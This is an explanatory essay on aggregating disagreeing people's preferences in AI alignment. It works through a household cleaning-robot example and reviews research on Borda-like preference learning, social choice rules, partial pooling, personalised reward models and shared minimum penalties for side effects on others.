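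Many systems don't collect ratings and only ask people which of two options they prefer. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) show in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that this restricts the choice of aggregation rule. They assume that a person's choices depend only on the difference between the two ratings, so the man who adds 8 to both still makes the same choices. But those 8 points change the result of the worst-off rule, so comparisons alone aren't enough to apply it. Under fairly weak conditions, the only rules that give the same ranking for every set of ratings that fits the comparisons are weighted sums, with the plain average as the natural case. This isn't an argument against protecting the worst-off person, but a designer who wants to do that has to collect a different kind of feedback.

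### The voting rule inside ordinary preference learning

Companies usually train chatbots on many people's comparisons of responses. They pool the comparisons, fit a single score to each response, and train the model to produce high-scoring responses. This process implicitly applies an aggregation rule, which Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) identified in *Distributional Preference Learning*.

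They use the term *hidden context* for anything that influences people's answers but that the learning system doesn't receive, such as who is answering. If people compare random pairs of options and the system has unlimited data, its scores rank the options in the same order as the *Borda count*, an old voting rule:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|} \sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of options and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons in which people choose $a$ over $b$. Giving an option one point each time a resident prefers it to another option produces the same ranking. With only two options, this is majority rule.

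With more options, the result can depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the robot could also block the stairs for an hour in the morning, which all five residents rate 4. The system lists four possible hours as separate options, though nobody minds which hour is chosen.

| Options | Points for noise | Points for moved belongings |
|---|---|---|
| Noise and moved belongings | 4 | 1 |
| Adding one hour on the stairs | 8 | 6 |
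| Adding four hours on the stairs | 20 | 21 |

In the last row, moved belongings overtake the noise although no resident has changed their mind. Vera ranks all four stair options between moved belongings and the noise, so each one widens the gap on her ballot. Her housemates rank all four at the bottom, where they don't affect the gap. The noise still has the lowest mean penalty, and a majority still prefers it to every alternative. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, so a designer can't assume that the learned scores will agree with the mean, even when the majority does.

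The ranking also depends on how often each option comes up in the comparisons. Shirali and colleagues examined 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys and calculated that changing these frequencies could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of them and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than a quarter of the comparisons to different options was enough to change the ranking. Whoever decides which of a robot's side effects to ask about can therefore influence the result without changing anyone's answers.

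Preference learning ranks options by their mean if people's disagreement is similar for every option. More exactly, the deviations from each option's mean must be independent and follow the same distribution, with mild restrictions on its shape. The house example doesn't meet this condition because everyone agrees about the belongings but not about the noise. Side effects will probably often not meet it either, since some bother nearly everybody and others bother only people with asthma or a baby.

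In general, comparisons don't contain enough information to recover the mean. Vera gives the same answers whether she rates the noise 10 or 20, because she prefers moved belongings either way, but the mean favours a different option in each case. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a college admissions chatbot whose customers are mostly well off. Most of them would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. The majority gains very little, while a few students may never learn how they could afford college. But Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving more weight to extreme preferences can be dangerous, because some people who hold them want terrible things.

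### Predicting a range instead of one score

Their remedy, *distributional preference learning*, predicts a range of scores for each option. In one version, option $a$ has a mean score $\mu_a$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_a$, and the model's probability that somebody prefers $a$ to $b$ is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. An ideal prediction for the house would give the noise a mean penalty of 2 with a standard deviation of 4, and moved belongings a penalty of 3 with no spread. A designer could then see that the lower average conceals a serious disagreement, or have the robot judge each option by the bad end of its range. The second choice comes close to the worst-off rule and would spare Vera.

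Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half the comparisons recorded which answer was more helpful and half which was less harmful, but the model's training data didn't label which were which. The method detected that information was missing. In one version, the visible text explained 53% of the estimated variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone.

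The researchers then checked how often each model preferred a harmful answer to a safe one, using prompts that people had written to trick chatbots. An ordinary model did so for 25.1% of the prompts. The two versions of the new method did worse when they compared answers by mean score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. When the researchers instead used a pessimistic score, near the bottom of each answer's range, the figures fell to 20.3% and 13.4%. Accuracy in judging helpfulness fell by about two percentage points.

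The benefit came from using the spread cautiously, not just from detecting it. The spread can also come from noise in one person's answers. Because the method learns from comparisons, it still can't distinguish Vera's 10 from a 20. The size of the range depends partly on the shape the designers assumed for it.

### What it helps to know about the people answering

The examples so far assume that nobody makes mistakes. Mistakes carry some information about intensity, as with Barnett and colleagues' less rational teachers, but pooling the answers destroys much of it.

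Suppose everyone in the house follows the Boltzmann-rational model with $\beta = 1$, and Vera rates the noise 20. Each of her housemates chooses moved belongings over noise 4.7% of the time, and Vera practically always does. If the answers are anonymous, the system's data show only that moved belongings win 23.8% of the comparisons. They would win the same share in a second house where all five residents rate moved belongings 1.16 points worse than noise. The mean favours moving the belongings in the first house and making noise in the second, but no amount of anonymous data can distinguish the houses. Shirali and colleagues prove that this problem arises for any continuous model of how people choose, whenever there are at least two options and two types of people.

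It helps to know which answers came from the same person, even without knowing who that person is. If a random resident of the first house answers the question twice, they choose moved belongings both times in about 20% of cases, because the resident is usually Vera when this happens. In the second house the figure is under 6%. Shirali and colleagues use linked answers like these to estimate $V$, how much the preference between two options varies from person to person. They then approximate the share of people who choose an option as

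$$\sigma(m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\sigma''(m)\,V.$$

Here $m$ is the average preference for that option over the alternative, $\sigma$ is the S-shaped curve that turns a preference into a probability, and $\sigma''$ is its second derivative. Ordinary training uses only the first term, as though everyone had the average preference. The correction doesn't require anyone to answer the same question twice, because a model can learn from linked answers to different questions. But it is an approximation, and it is weakest for people like Vera, who chooses moved belongings twice in a row almost every time, whether she rates the noise 10 or 20.

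The true average can be recovered if every type of person answers every question. One method keeps only the unanimous rounds. If Vera rates the noise 20, the five preferences for moved belongings over noise are −3 four times and +17 once, which add up to +5. The residents then unanimously choose moved belongings about 148 ($e^5$) times as often as noise. If she rates it 10, the sum is −5 and the ratio reverses. Because the sum always has the same sign as the mean, the unanimous rounds always favour the same option as the mean.

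These five people almost never all agree. If Vera rates the noise 10, about one round in 1,300 is unanimous, and if she rates it 20, about one in 200,000. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types of people, any method that trains the model directly on the answers must discard every disagreement to reach the right result. The practical alternative is to learn a separate reward for each type and then average them, which takes more training and storage.

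One test used a language model and three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The unanimous answers raised a reward model's agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9%. To get them, the researchers kept drawing answers for each pair of texts until all three types agreed, which is easy with simulated users but very tedious with real ones.

### The case for choosing a rule openly

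*Social choice theory* studies rules for turning many people's preferences into one decision. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, argue that AI developers should draw on this theory. Any system that learns from several people already combines their views, often through a rule that nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues expect a deliberately chosen rule to be fairer and more widely accepted. They also expect input from a varied group to be more accurate on questions of fact, because somebody is more likely to notice what the others missed.

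Designers can also use the theory to anticipate known problems. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the Borda count works poorly with *clones*, options that people consider nearly identical, like the four hours on the stairs. They worry about this because a chatbot can produce many versions of one answer. A robot can likewise produce hundreds of routes that differ by a single step.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that combine individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If a rule always gives a consistent ranking, follows any unanimous preference, and ranks two options using only people's preferences between those two, it must make one person a dictator. Designers usually give up the last condition, and the stairs example shows what can happen when they do. The theorem applies to rankings, so taking the mean of ratings avoids this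 result, but only if Vera's 10 is comparable with everybody else's.

Conitzer and colleagues propose adding an explicit rule for combining people's judgements to training, so that anyone who dislikes the rule can at least see what it is. Several people could rank the same responses, and the system would learn from the group ranking that the rule produces. Alternatively, a model could learn to predict each person's ratings from facts about that person. The designers would then simulate the ratings of a representative population and combine them using the rule.

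People may misreport their ratings to get the outcome they want. Under the mean, Vera can get the hall cleaned in the evening by claiming that the noise is a 16. One housemate can then reverse the decision by claiming that moved shoes are a 5. Capping the scale at 10 prevents Vera's exaggeration, but it also prevents her from reporting a true rating of 20. Conitzer and colleagues describe a rater who thinks a response deserves 3 and expects two others to give it 6. By reporting 0, this rater lowers the mean from 5 to 4, while the median stays at 6. The median resists such tactics as long as people only want to bring that one combined rating closer to their own. But in general, every reasonable voting rule sometimes rewards dishonesty.

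Deciding what people should vote on is also hard. Nobody can rank all of a robot's possible policies, and people become indecisive when their answers have moral consequences, as Conitzer and colleagues note. Group rankings need several people to judge the same event, which is expensive for chatbots and often impossible for a scratch that a robot leaves in somebody's kitchen. Simulated ratings avoid this problem, but people with unusual tolerances, whose votes matter most here, are probably the hardest to predict.

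Shirali and colleagues add that choosing an aggregation rule is a social and policy question as much as a technical one. For example, a policymaker might reasonably give disadvantaged people more weight. They also think nobody should treat a trained policy as a statement of what a population collectively wants, even if the averaging is correct. Having the robot clean at night because the mean penalty was 2 is a usable decision, but it doesn't mean that Vera has agreed to it.

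### Changing the raters, the scale and the rule

*Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, presented by Ali, Zhao and colleagues at the AI conference AAAI in 2026, examines how much these choices matter in practice. The study recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Each person rated five chatbot responses on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness, for a total of 27,375 ratings. The prompts all concerned gender, and the responses came from a model without safety training. About three people rated each response, and they gave different ratings in 85.3% of cases.

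Men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44% more emotionally aware than White participants did. To find out whether training carries these differences into a model, the researchers trained separate language models on equal amounts of feedback from different groups. They repeated this with seven base models and used another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to score the results.

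Models that learned from women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those that learned from men's. On emotional awareness, models that learned from liberals scored 0.049 higher than those that learned from conservatives, and models that learned from White participants scored 0.046 higher than those that learned from Black participants. These differences are small but statistically reliable. They don't show that one group gives better feedback, because GPT-4o-mini's scores also depend on somebody's idea of emotional awareness. Its scores agreed with those of human experts 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether Black participants would have agreed with the experts.

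The rating scale had a modest effect. Training on five-point ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings. The two-point version left out all neutral answers, so part of its disadvantage may come from having less data.

The treatment of disagreement made the largest difference:

| What the model learned from | Change in toxicity score |
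|---|---|
| Every individual rating | −0.242 |
| The average rating for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority rating | −0.158 |
| The first person's rating | −0.146 |
| Only responses with unanimous ratings | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is a useful signal that majority voting suppresses. The results could also reflect the amount of training data, because keeping every rating gives about three times as many examples as keeping one per response, and few responses had unanimous ratings. The difference in data may well explain the poor result in the last row, but it doesn't easily explain why averaging, which also gives one rating per response, did almost as well as keeping every rating. Taking the majority rating of three people was barely better than asking one person, so it seems to waste most of what the other two contributed.

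But a rule could reduce toxicity without representing people fairly, by giving more weight to those who are most easily offended, and many designers would be content with that. The study also concerns text rather than actions. A rater can read a whole response before judging it, while a resident has to notice a side effect first and then live with whatever the robot does next.

### Who gets a vote

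Suppose the noise also wakes a neighbour, who rates it 10 and doesn't mind the residents' shoes being moved. The total for the noise rises from 10 to 20, while the total for moved belongings stays at 15, so including the neighbour changes the robot's choice under the mean. Under majority rule, it would take four such neighbours to outvote the sound sleepers. Deciding whether to ask people other than the residents may matter more than choosing the aggregation rule.

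Conitzer and colleagues start by considering everyone the system will affect, including people who never use it, as people to consult. Asking them all is rarely feasible, so they suggest consulting a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or letting people elect representatives or delegate their votes. Small children and animals would need someone to speak for them. In practice, developers have mostly recruited raters through online job markets, which supply whoever is available. Conitzer and colleagues also question whether every vote should count equally, since some raters know more than others and some merely repeat what they have heard. Giving experts extra weight makes sense for questions about $N$, such as whether the noise reaches the house next door, but is much harder to justify for the neighbour's own $\theta$.

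If the neighbour can't vote, the robot can try to estimate how its actions will affect them. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues do this by adding a term to the agent's reward when it finishes its task:

$$\gamma \sum_i \alpha_i \sum_j P(V_{ij})\, V_j^{(i)}(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the state in which the agent leaves the environment. Each $V_j^{(i)}$ is one guess about how well person $i$ will be able to do from that state, and $P(V_{ij})$ is the probability that the guess is right. The "caring coefficient" $\alpha_i$ sets how much weight person $i$ gets. Replacing the sum over people with a minimum gives a rule that considers only the worst-off person.

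In one of their simulations, an agent prepares food containing peanuts in a shared kitchen. An agent with no concern for others leaves the mess, and the next person can't cook. An agent that imagines only its own future needs will wipe the kitchen down in one step, but the next person has an allergy and still can't cook. An agent that considers this person's welfare takes two steps to disinfect the kitchen, without anyone having to complain.

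The coefficients strongly affect what the agent does. In another simulation, the shortest path to an exit crosses somebody's garden, and the owner loses 20 points whenever a person walks through. If the owner's coefficient is 0, the agent takes the short path. If it is 1, the agent walks around. If it is 10, the agent spends 50 points, more than twice what the owner would lose from one crossing, on a fence that also forces a third person to take the long way.

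In these simulations, people take turns. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the work, also lets them act at the same time. In one task, the agent lost 1 point by returning a shared key but saved the other person 90, so even a tiny coefficient was enough to make it return the key. Disagreements about harm are harder to settle when the gains and losses are closer in size.

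A related approach counts what other people can still do, without estimating how much they would mind. In a simulation by Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues, an agent has to leave a key where others may need it. The nearest place is accessible to 40% of them, a farther one to 80%, and the farthest to everybody. The agent walks farther as the coefficient rises. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) similarly defines negative side effects by their impact on what other agents can do. This approach avoids comparing Vera's 10 with anybody else's, but it treats every lost ability alike. It may also miss harms such as a week of bad sleep, which doesn't necessarily stop someone from doing anything in particular.

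All of these methods need information about the absent people. In most of the experiments, the researchers told the agent what the next person wanted. The 2021 version says that it doesn't address how to obtain realistic estimates, though it mentions observation, simulation and crowdsourcing as possible sources. If the robot wrongly assumes that the neighbour sleeps as soundly as most of the residents, it will keep cleaning at night, and the neighbour will still have no way to correct it.

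## One penalty for everyone or one for each user

A company that sells the same cleaning robot to thousands of households doesn't need a single decision for all of them, as Vera and her housemates do for their shared hall. It can give every robot one *shared* penalty, averaged over all users. It can give each user a *separate* penalty, learned only from that person's feedback, which also makes it easy to remove that person's data later. Or it can use *partial pooling*, which estimates each person's penalty from both their own feedback and the group's, giving their own more weight as it accumulates.

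Suppose the average user assigns a penalty of 2 to noise at night, while Vera's reports average 10. If all users share one penalty, it stays at about 2 however often she complains. Giving each user a separate penalty raises Vera's to 10 after her first report, but it would do the same for a sound sleeper who pressed the wrong button by mistake.

### How much one person's reports should count

Partial pooling estimates person $i$'s penalty as

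$$\hat{R}_i = w\,\bar{y}_i + (1-w)\,\mu, \qquad w = \frac{n}{n + \sigma^2/\tau^2}.$$

Here $n$ is the number of reports from that person, $\bar{y}_i$ is the average of those reports, and $\mu$ is the group's average. As before, $\sigma^2$ measures the noise in one person's answers and $\tau^2$ the stable disagreement between people. Gelman and Pardoe (2004), in *Bayesian measures of explained variance and pooling in multilevel (hierarchical) models*, write the same rule in terms of a *pooling factor*, which equals $1-w$.

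With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the group's average counts as much as four of Vera's own reports:

| Vera's reports | Weight on her own average | Estimated penalty for the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 3.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 6 |
| 16 | 0.8 | 8.4 |

This is slow for Vera, but it suits most users. If the system has enough users to know $\mu$ accurately, the average squared errors of the three designs are:

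| Reports per user | Shared | Separate | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.8 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 16 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

A separate penalty is less accurate than a shared one until the user has sent more than $\sigma^2/\tau^2$ reports, which is four in this case. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in one user's reports, and $\tau^2$ is the variance of the true penalty between users. Separate penalties therefore make sense early only if users disagree a lot and each user answers consistently.

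The system can estimate both variances from its data. The University of Toronto lecture notes *Hierarchical (Multilevel) Models* do this for 919 measurements of radon, a radioactive gas, in 85 Minnesota counties. One county had only two measurements, which averaged 2.60 on a logarithmic scale. The variance was 0.637 within counties and 0.096 between them, so their average got a weight of 0.23. Partial pooling lowered the county's estimate to 1.61, much closer to the average county's 1.31.

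But knowing the variances isn't enough to estimate the penalty of somebody like Vera. The formula works best if people's penalties follow a bell curve, and with $\tau^2 = 1$ she is eight standard deviations from the average, which is practically impossible on that curve. The same average and variance also fit a population in which 64 of every 65 users would assign 1.875 and the other one would assign 10. If the system knew that these two types existed, a single report of 10 would raise its estimate for that user to about 9.9 instead of 3.6. One of the models in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) sorts users into types this way. Designers who expect a few people to be very sensitive should probably do the same.

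### New users, rare side effects and small groups

A new user has sent no reports, so $w = 0$ and the robot uses the group's average. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) similarly notes that when a system learns from people's choices, everything it assumes about a user before the first choice comes from the prior. The robot can still allow for its uncertainty. On a bell curve with $\tau^2 = 1$, about 95% of users would assign the noise a penalty between 0 and 4, so the robot could start at 4 as a precaution and lower the penalty later.

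The agent could also ask a new user about their preferences. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* uses data from earlier users to learn which preferences tend to go together, then chooses questions for the new user. If people who mind noise also tend to mind bright lights, the agent can learn about both from one answer.

Other people's data can't replace the user's own answer, though. In a study for *After Talking with 1,000 Personas* (2026), participants preferred an assistant's personalised replies to its ordinary ones 62% of the time in everyday situations. The researchers concluded that data from a population can identify what people commonly differ about, but not what each person wants. A robot can therefore learn from other households that noise is worth asking about, but not whether this user sleeps soundly.

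For rare side effects, the personal part of the estimate may never matter much. Suppose a robot knocks something over twice a year and its owner reports half of these accidents. It will take four years to collect four reports and reach a weight of 0.5. If hardly anybody reports the same kind of accident twice, the system also can't separate $\sigma^2$ from $\tau^2$. In practice, the group's average will determine the penalty. Using the average is fine for broken glass, which almost everyone minds, but worse for side effects that people disagree about.

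A penalty pooled across all users can be too low for a small group. Suppose the robot often leaves a box in the corridor. Most people step over it and assign a penalty of 2, but wheelchair users can't get past and assign 10. With pooling, the penalty for each new wheelchair user starts at 2, and that user has to complain four times to raise it to 6.

The system can also pull each person's estimate towards their group's average, and each group's average towards the population average. Suppose group averages have a variance of 5, and three wheelchair users each report the box once, with their reports averaging 10. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\tau^2 = 1$, the variance of this average around the group's true value is $(4+1)/3 \approx 1.67$. The average gets a weight of $5/(5+1.67) = 0.75$, so the group's estimated penalty is $0.75 \times 10 + 0.25 \times 2 = 8$. For a fourth wheelchair user who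 hasn't reported anything yet, the system starts with a penalty of 8 instead of the population average of 2.

This works only if the system knows who uses a wheelchair, and some people would rather not share that with the manufacturer of their vacuum cleaner. The designers also have to think of the group in advance, which brings back some of the need for foresight that learning from users was supposed to remove.

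### The three designs in a health app

*IntelligentPooling* (Tomkins, Liao and colleagues, 2020) compared the three designs for a phone app that suggests short walks. Too many suggestions can lead people to ignore the app or delete it, so an unwanted suggestion is a kind of side effect. The pooled model gives each user the group's parameters plus a personal deviation, and it re-estimates the variances as data arrive.

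They first built simulated users from the records of an earlier trial with 41 people. The shared model did well when users responded alike and worse the more they differed. Separate models learned so slowly that they approached the shared model's performance only when users differed the most. In one simulation, the app should have sent activity suggestions to half the users in 75% of situations and to the other half in 25%, a gap of 50 percentage points. The shared model produced a gap of 3 points, separate models 16 and partial pooling 23. Partial pooling still fell well short, perhaps partly because a bell curve describes two distinct groups poorly.

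The researchers then tried partial pooling with 10 real participants in a 90-day trial. The app had up to 450 chances per person to decide whether to send a suggestion, but only about 23% were usable, because people were sometimes already active or had lost their internet connection. During the trial, the partially pooled model estimated that suggestions helped one participant but showed little sign that they helped another in the same circumstances. With one model for everyone, the app might have sent the second person too many suggestions.

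Tomkins and colleagues present the trial as evidence that the method is workable, not that it improves health. All 10 participants used the pooled model, so the trial can't show how they would have done with the other designs.

### Personal offsets in language models

A similar structure appears in personalised training for language models. Li, Lipton and Leqi (2024), in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, represent user $u$ as

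$$e_u = e_0 + o_u,$$

where $e_0$ is a list of numbers shared by all users and $o_u$ is a personal offset. The model receives $e_u$ along with the text, so it can score the same response differently for different people. A new user has no offset, and the system falls back on $e_0$.

The training uses each comparison both with the user's identity and without it. The part without it keeps $e_0$ useful on its own and makes the model less likely to overfit to one person. In one test, a reward model trained on more than 23,000 comparisons of text summaries by 10 people. The researchers then measured how often it picked the summary that a person had preferred:

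| Training | The 10 known users | Unseen users |
|---|---|---|
| No personalisation | 60.27% | 59.20% |
| With and without identity | 61.72% | 60.65% |
| With identity only | 58.59% | 57.10% |

Without the shared part of the training, personalisation did worse than no personalisation, even with an average of over 2,000 comparisons per person. With both parts, accuracy rose by 1.45 percentage points for known users and by exactly the same amount for unseen users, who had no offsets. Most of the gain may therefore come from a better shared model rather than from personalisation.

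Ordinary users also supply much less data. *One Adapts to Any* (2026), which adapts a reward model to new users from a few examples, uses one dataset in which 1,287 people had an average of six conversations each. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) handles small samples by describing each person as a mixture of shared reward functions, so the system only has to estimate the mixture weights.

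Such methods don't always work well. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (2026) tested two other recent methods, which picked the user's preferred response only 50% to 59% of the time, where guessing at random would get 50%. The users were artificial and the underlying models were small, so larger systems may do better.

### Questions before acting and corrections afterwards

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework, PAHF, that keeps written notes about each user instead of numerical offsets. Before acting, the agent looks up its notes about the user and asks a question if the request is still ambiguous. It then acts on the notes and any answer. If the result is wrong, the user corrects it, and a language model decides whether the correction contains a preference worth keeping. If it does, the agent adds a note or rewrites the most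 similar existing one.

In their example, Kate asks for her favourite drink. The agent has no notes about her, so it asks what she likes and learns that it is Coke. When she is sleepy, it brings Coke again, and she says she prefers tea at those times. Later her preference changes to coffee, but the agent confidently brings tea until she corrects it.

Liang and colleagues also explain mathematically why both kinds of feedback are useful. Suppose an agent does $T$ tasks, a share $\gamma$ of them are ambiguous, and the user's preferences change $K$ times. Before each ambiguous task, the agent asks $k$ questions that each divide the possibilities evenly among $m$ answers. Up to a constant factor, the expected number of mistakes is then at most

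$$K + \gamma T m^{-k}.$$

With 1,000 tasks, 200 of them ambiguous, and two questions with four possible answers each, the second term is 12.5. More questions would reduce that term, but they wouldn't reduce $K$, because an agent with a clear but outdated note sees no ambiguity and doesn't ask. The bound also assumes that the user corrects the first mistake after every change. At a report rate of 0.1, the agent would make ten mistakes on average before it received a correction, so the first term would be about $10K$.

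The researchers tested the framework with 40 simulated users of a robot in homes and offices and 20 simulated shoppers. The agents learned each user's preferences and then took a test without any feedback. Next, the researchers changed the preferences, let the agents learn again, and gave them a second test. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent completed correctly:

| Agent | Robot, original preferences | Robot, changed preferences | Shopping, original preferences | Shopping, changed preferences |
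|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both (PAHF) | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

In the robot tasks, after the change, the agent that could only ask questions did worse than one with no memory. Its notes were out of date, and it had largely stopped asking. In the shopping tasks, however, the same agent improved after the change, though it still trailed the agents that received corrections.

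Adding questions to corrections raised the scores by only 0.5 to 3.4 percentage points. The questions helped more earlier, by preventing mistakes while the agents were still learning. This matters for side effects because a correction usually comes after the agent has caused one, such as a dirty rug.

Partial pooling adapts to change more slowly. Suppose Vera moves to a quieter bedroom and now assigns the noise a penalty of 2. After sixteen old reports of 10 and sixteen new ones of 2, the pooled estimate is still 5.6. PAHF can rewrite its note after a single correction, but a careless correction can erase a correct note. One compromise is to give recent reports more weight, as Tomkins and colleagues do in a version of their model that lets people's responses vary over time.

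PAHF's tests mainly measure whether the agent gives the user the right thing, such as tea instead of Coke. They don't measure damage to anyone else, so making coffee when a housemate hates the smell wouldn't affect the score.

### Who bears the harm

A personal penalty is reasonable for side effects that affect only the user. If Vera lived by herself, she could decide how to weigh her sleep against having the robot move her shoes, and nobody else would have grounds to object.

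In a shared home, a personal penalty lets one person allow the robot to harm another. Suppose Vera lives with Omar, who owns the robot, sleeps soundly, and always reports 0 for the noise. The robot takes no feedback from Vera. A separate penalty would be 0 from Omar's first report. With partial pooling, the penalty starts at the group's average of 2 but falls to 0.4 after sixteen reports from Omar. As the robot learns more about Omar, Vera loses most of the limited protection the group's average gave her, even though the noise affects her as much as before.

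The same problem affects a carer who has to climb over furniture the robot moved, or a pedestrian whom a car splashes because its owner is in a hurry. More feedback from the owner doesn't help, because the penalty should depend on the tolerance of whoever bears the effect.

The system therefore has to work out who that is. *RobotValues* (2026), a set of test scenarios for household robots, requires each scenario to list everyone the robot's decision materially affects. Living in the house isn't enough to be listed. A robot could draw up a similar list before deciding whose penalty to apply, but it would first have to notice the people affected.

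*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that personalisation can weaken protections everyone should share. It compares eight methods of personalised preference learning on three datasets. The methods' performance differed by up to 36% when users strongly disagreed, and personalisation caused up to 20% "safety misalignment". Both figures are maximums from language models, so we can't use them to estimate how often a personalised robot would harm a housemate.

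### A minimum that users can't lower

One solution is to set a shared minimum penalty for effects on other people and allow personal settings only to raise it. If $F(s,a)$ is the minimum for an action in a state and $R_i(s,a)$ is user $i$'s own penalty, the robot plans with

$$\max\big(F(s,a),\, R_i(s,a)\big).$$

With a minimum of 6 for noise at night, Omar's 0.4 becomes 6, while a user whose own penalty is 8.4 keeps it.

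But Omar can get around this rule without lowering any penalty. Suppose the robot can clean the hall either at night, which wakes Vera at a penalty of 6, or in the evening, when it has to move Omar's shoes at a penalty of 3. It cleans in the evening because that penalty is lower. If Omar raises the penalty for moving his shoes to 20, the robot will go back to cleaning at night. The rule permits this because he has only made a setting stricter.

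He can also reduce the slack to zero. The robot will then clean at night if moving the shoes makes the job take longer, no matter how high the noise penalty is.

To prevent this, the designers have to restrict what the robot does as well as the numbers it plans with. They could extend the lexicographic ranking that Saisubramanian and colleagues use. The task would still come first, but with a minimum slack that users can't reduce. Effects on other people would come next, and the user's own preferences last. Omar's 20 would then matter only when the robot chose between plans equally good for Vera. Applied strictly, this ranking would make the robot move every shoe in the hall to spare her a faint sound, so the second level probably needs some slack too.

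A minimum penalty would be paternalistic if it also covered effects on the user alone. Someone who would rather have a clean floor by breakfast than a spotless rug should be able to make that choice about their own rug. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of preferences for robot autonomy in household tasks, cites earlier research which found that physically disabled people's sense of control over a care robot significantly affected whether they intended to use it. A protective setting that takes away control could therefore lead people not to use the robot at all.

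In *Towards Natural Language Environment* (2026), many participants wanted household robots to start with limited autonomy and gain more as they adapted to the user. Some also wanted to keep robots away from certain areas or items. A shared minimum is compatible with both, because users could still add their own restrictions. But the participants discussed how much freedom a robot should have, not whether their housemates should be able to limit it.

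Unusual needs are harder to accommodate. Someone with poor hearing may need the robot to speak loudly, and someone who uses a wheelchair may need it to move other people's chairs. A minimum penalty based on typical households could stop the robot from doing what these users bought it for. It might be better to let only the person who bears an effect lower the penalty for it. Vera could then agree to loud speech during the day. This only works if she is free to refuse, and a live-in carer may not be if their employer owns the robot. The rule also doesn't work for strangers, since the robot can't ask every pedestrian for permission.

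Many effects are also hard to classify as private or shared. A dirty rug affects only its owner unless a housemate paid for half of it, and disinfectant spray in the home of someone who lives alone affects only that person unless a friend with asthma visits. If the robot wrongly treats a private effect as shared, the user will probably notice that it is too cautious and can complain. But someone harmed by a shared effect that the robot treats as private may have no way to report it. This is a good reason to treat doubtful effects as shared at first, unless that would block something the user depends on, such as help getting out of bed.

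### Two people and one robot

Even if the system assigns every penalty to the right person, the same robot still has to respect both Vera's and Omar's penalties at once. PAHF doesn't solve this as it stands, because it keeps each user's notes separate. If Omar asked for a clean hall, the agent would consult only his notes, so his preferences would determine how much Vera had to put up with. The same would happen to Omar when Vera gave the instruction.

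Civit, Andriella and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction*, have the robot weigh arguments for and against each option. In their case study, a robot helps to assess a person's frailty while the caregiver and the care recipient want different things. Each option and each argument starts with a base score $b$ between 0 and 1. The robot adds up the strengths of the arguments for an option and subtracts the strengths of those against it, which gives a total $E$. The option's final strength is

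$$\begin{cases} b + (1-b)\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E > 0, \\[2ex] b - b\,\dfrac{E^2}{1+E^2} & \text{if } E \leq 0. \end{cases}$$

Suppose cleaning at night has a base score of 0.5. Omar's shoes in the hall are an argument for it with a strength of 0.4, and Vera being asleep is an argument against it with a strength of 0.9. The arguments total −0.5, so the option's strength falls to 0.4. If Vera goes away for the weekend, the argument against it drops to 0 and the option's strength rises to 0.57. If cleaning in the evening has a strength of 0.5 throughout, the robot switches to cleaning at night while she is away.

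Vera and Omar could inspect these arguments to see why the robot made its choice, and they could add new ones without retraining it. But somebody has to set the base scores, which largely determine how the robot weighs Vera's sleep against Omar's shoes. The case study illustrates the method but doesn't test whether real caregivers and patients would accept the results. Civit and colleagues say that situations in which robots decide between several users' competing preferences are largely unexplored.

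Another option is to give each person a limit on their own penalty. Suppose Vera and Omar rate each cleaning of the hall as follows:

| Time | Vera's penalty | Omar's penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Night | 10 | 0 |
| Evening | 3 | 7 |

The mean penalty is 5 for both times, so it doesn't favour either. Suppose Vera and Omar will each accept an average penalty of up to 5. Always cleaning at night would exceed Vera's limit, and always cleaning in the evening would exceed Omar's. If the robot cleans at night twice a week and in the evening on the other five days, they both average exactly 5.

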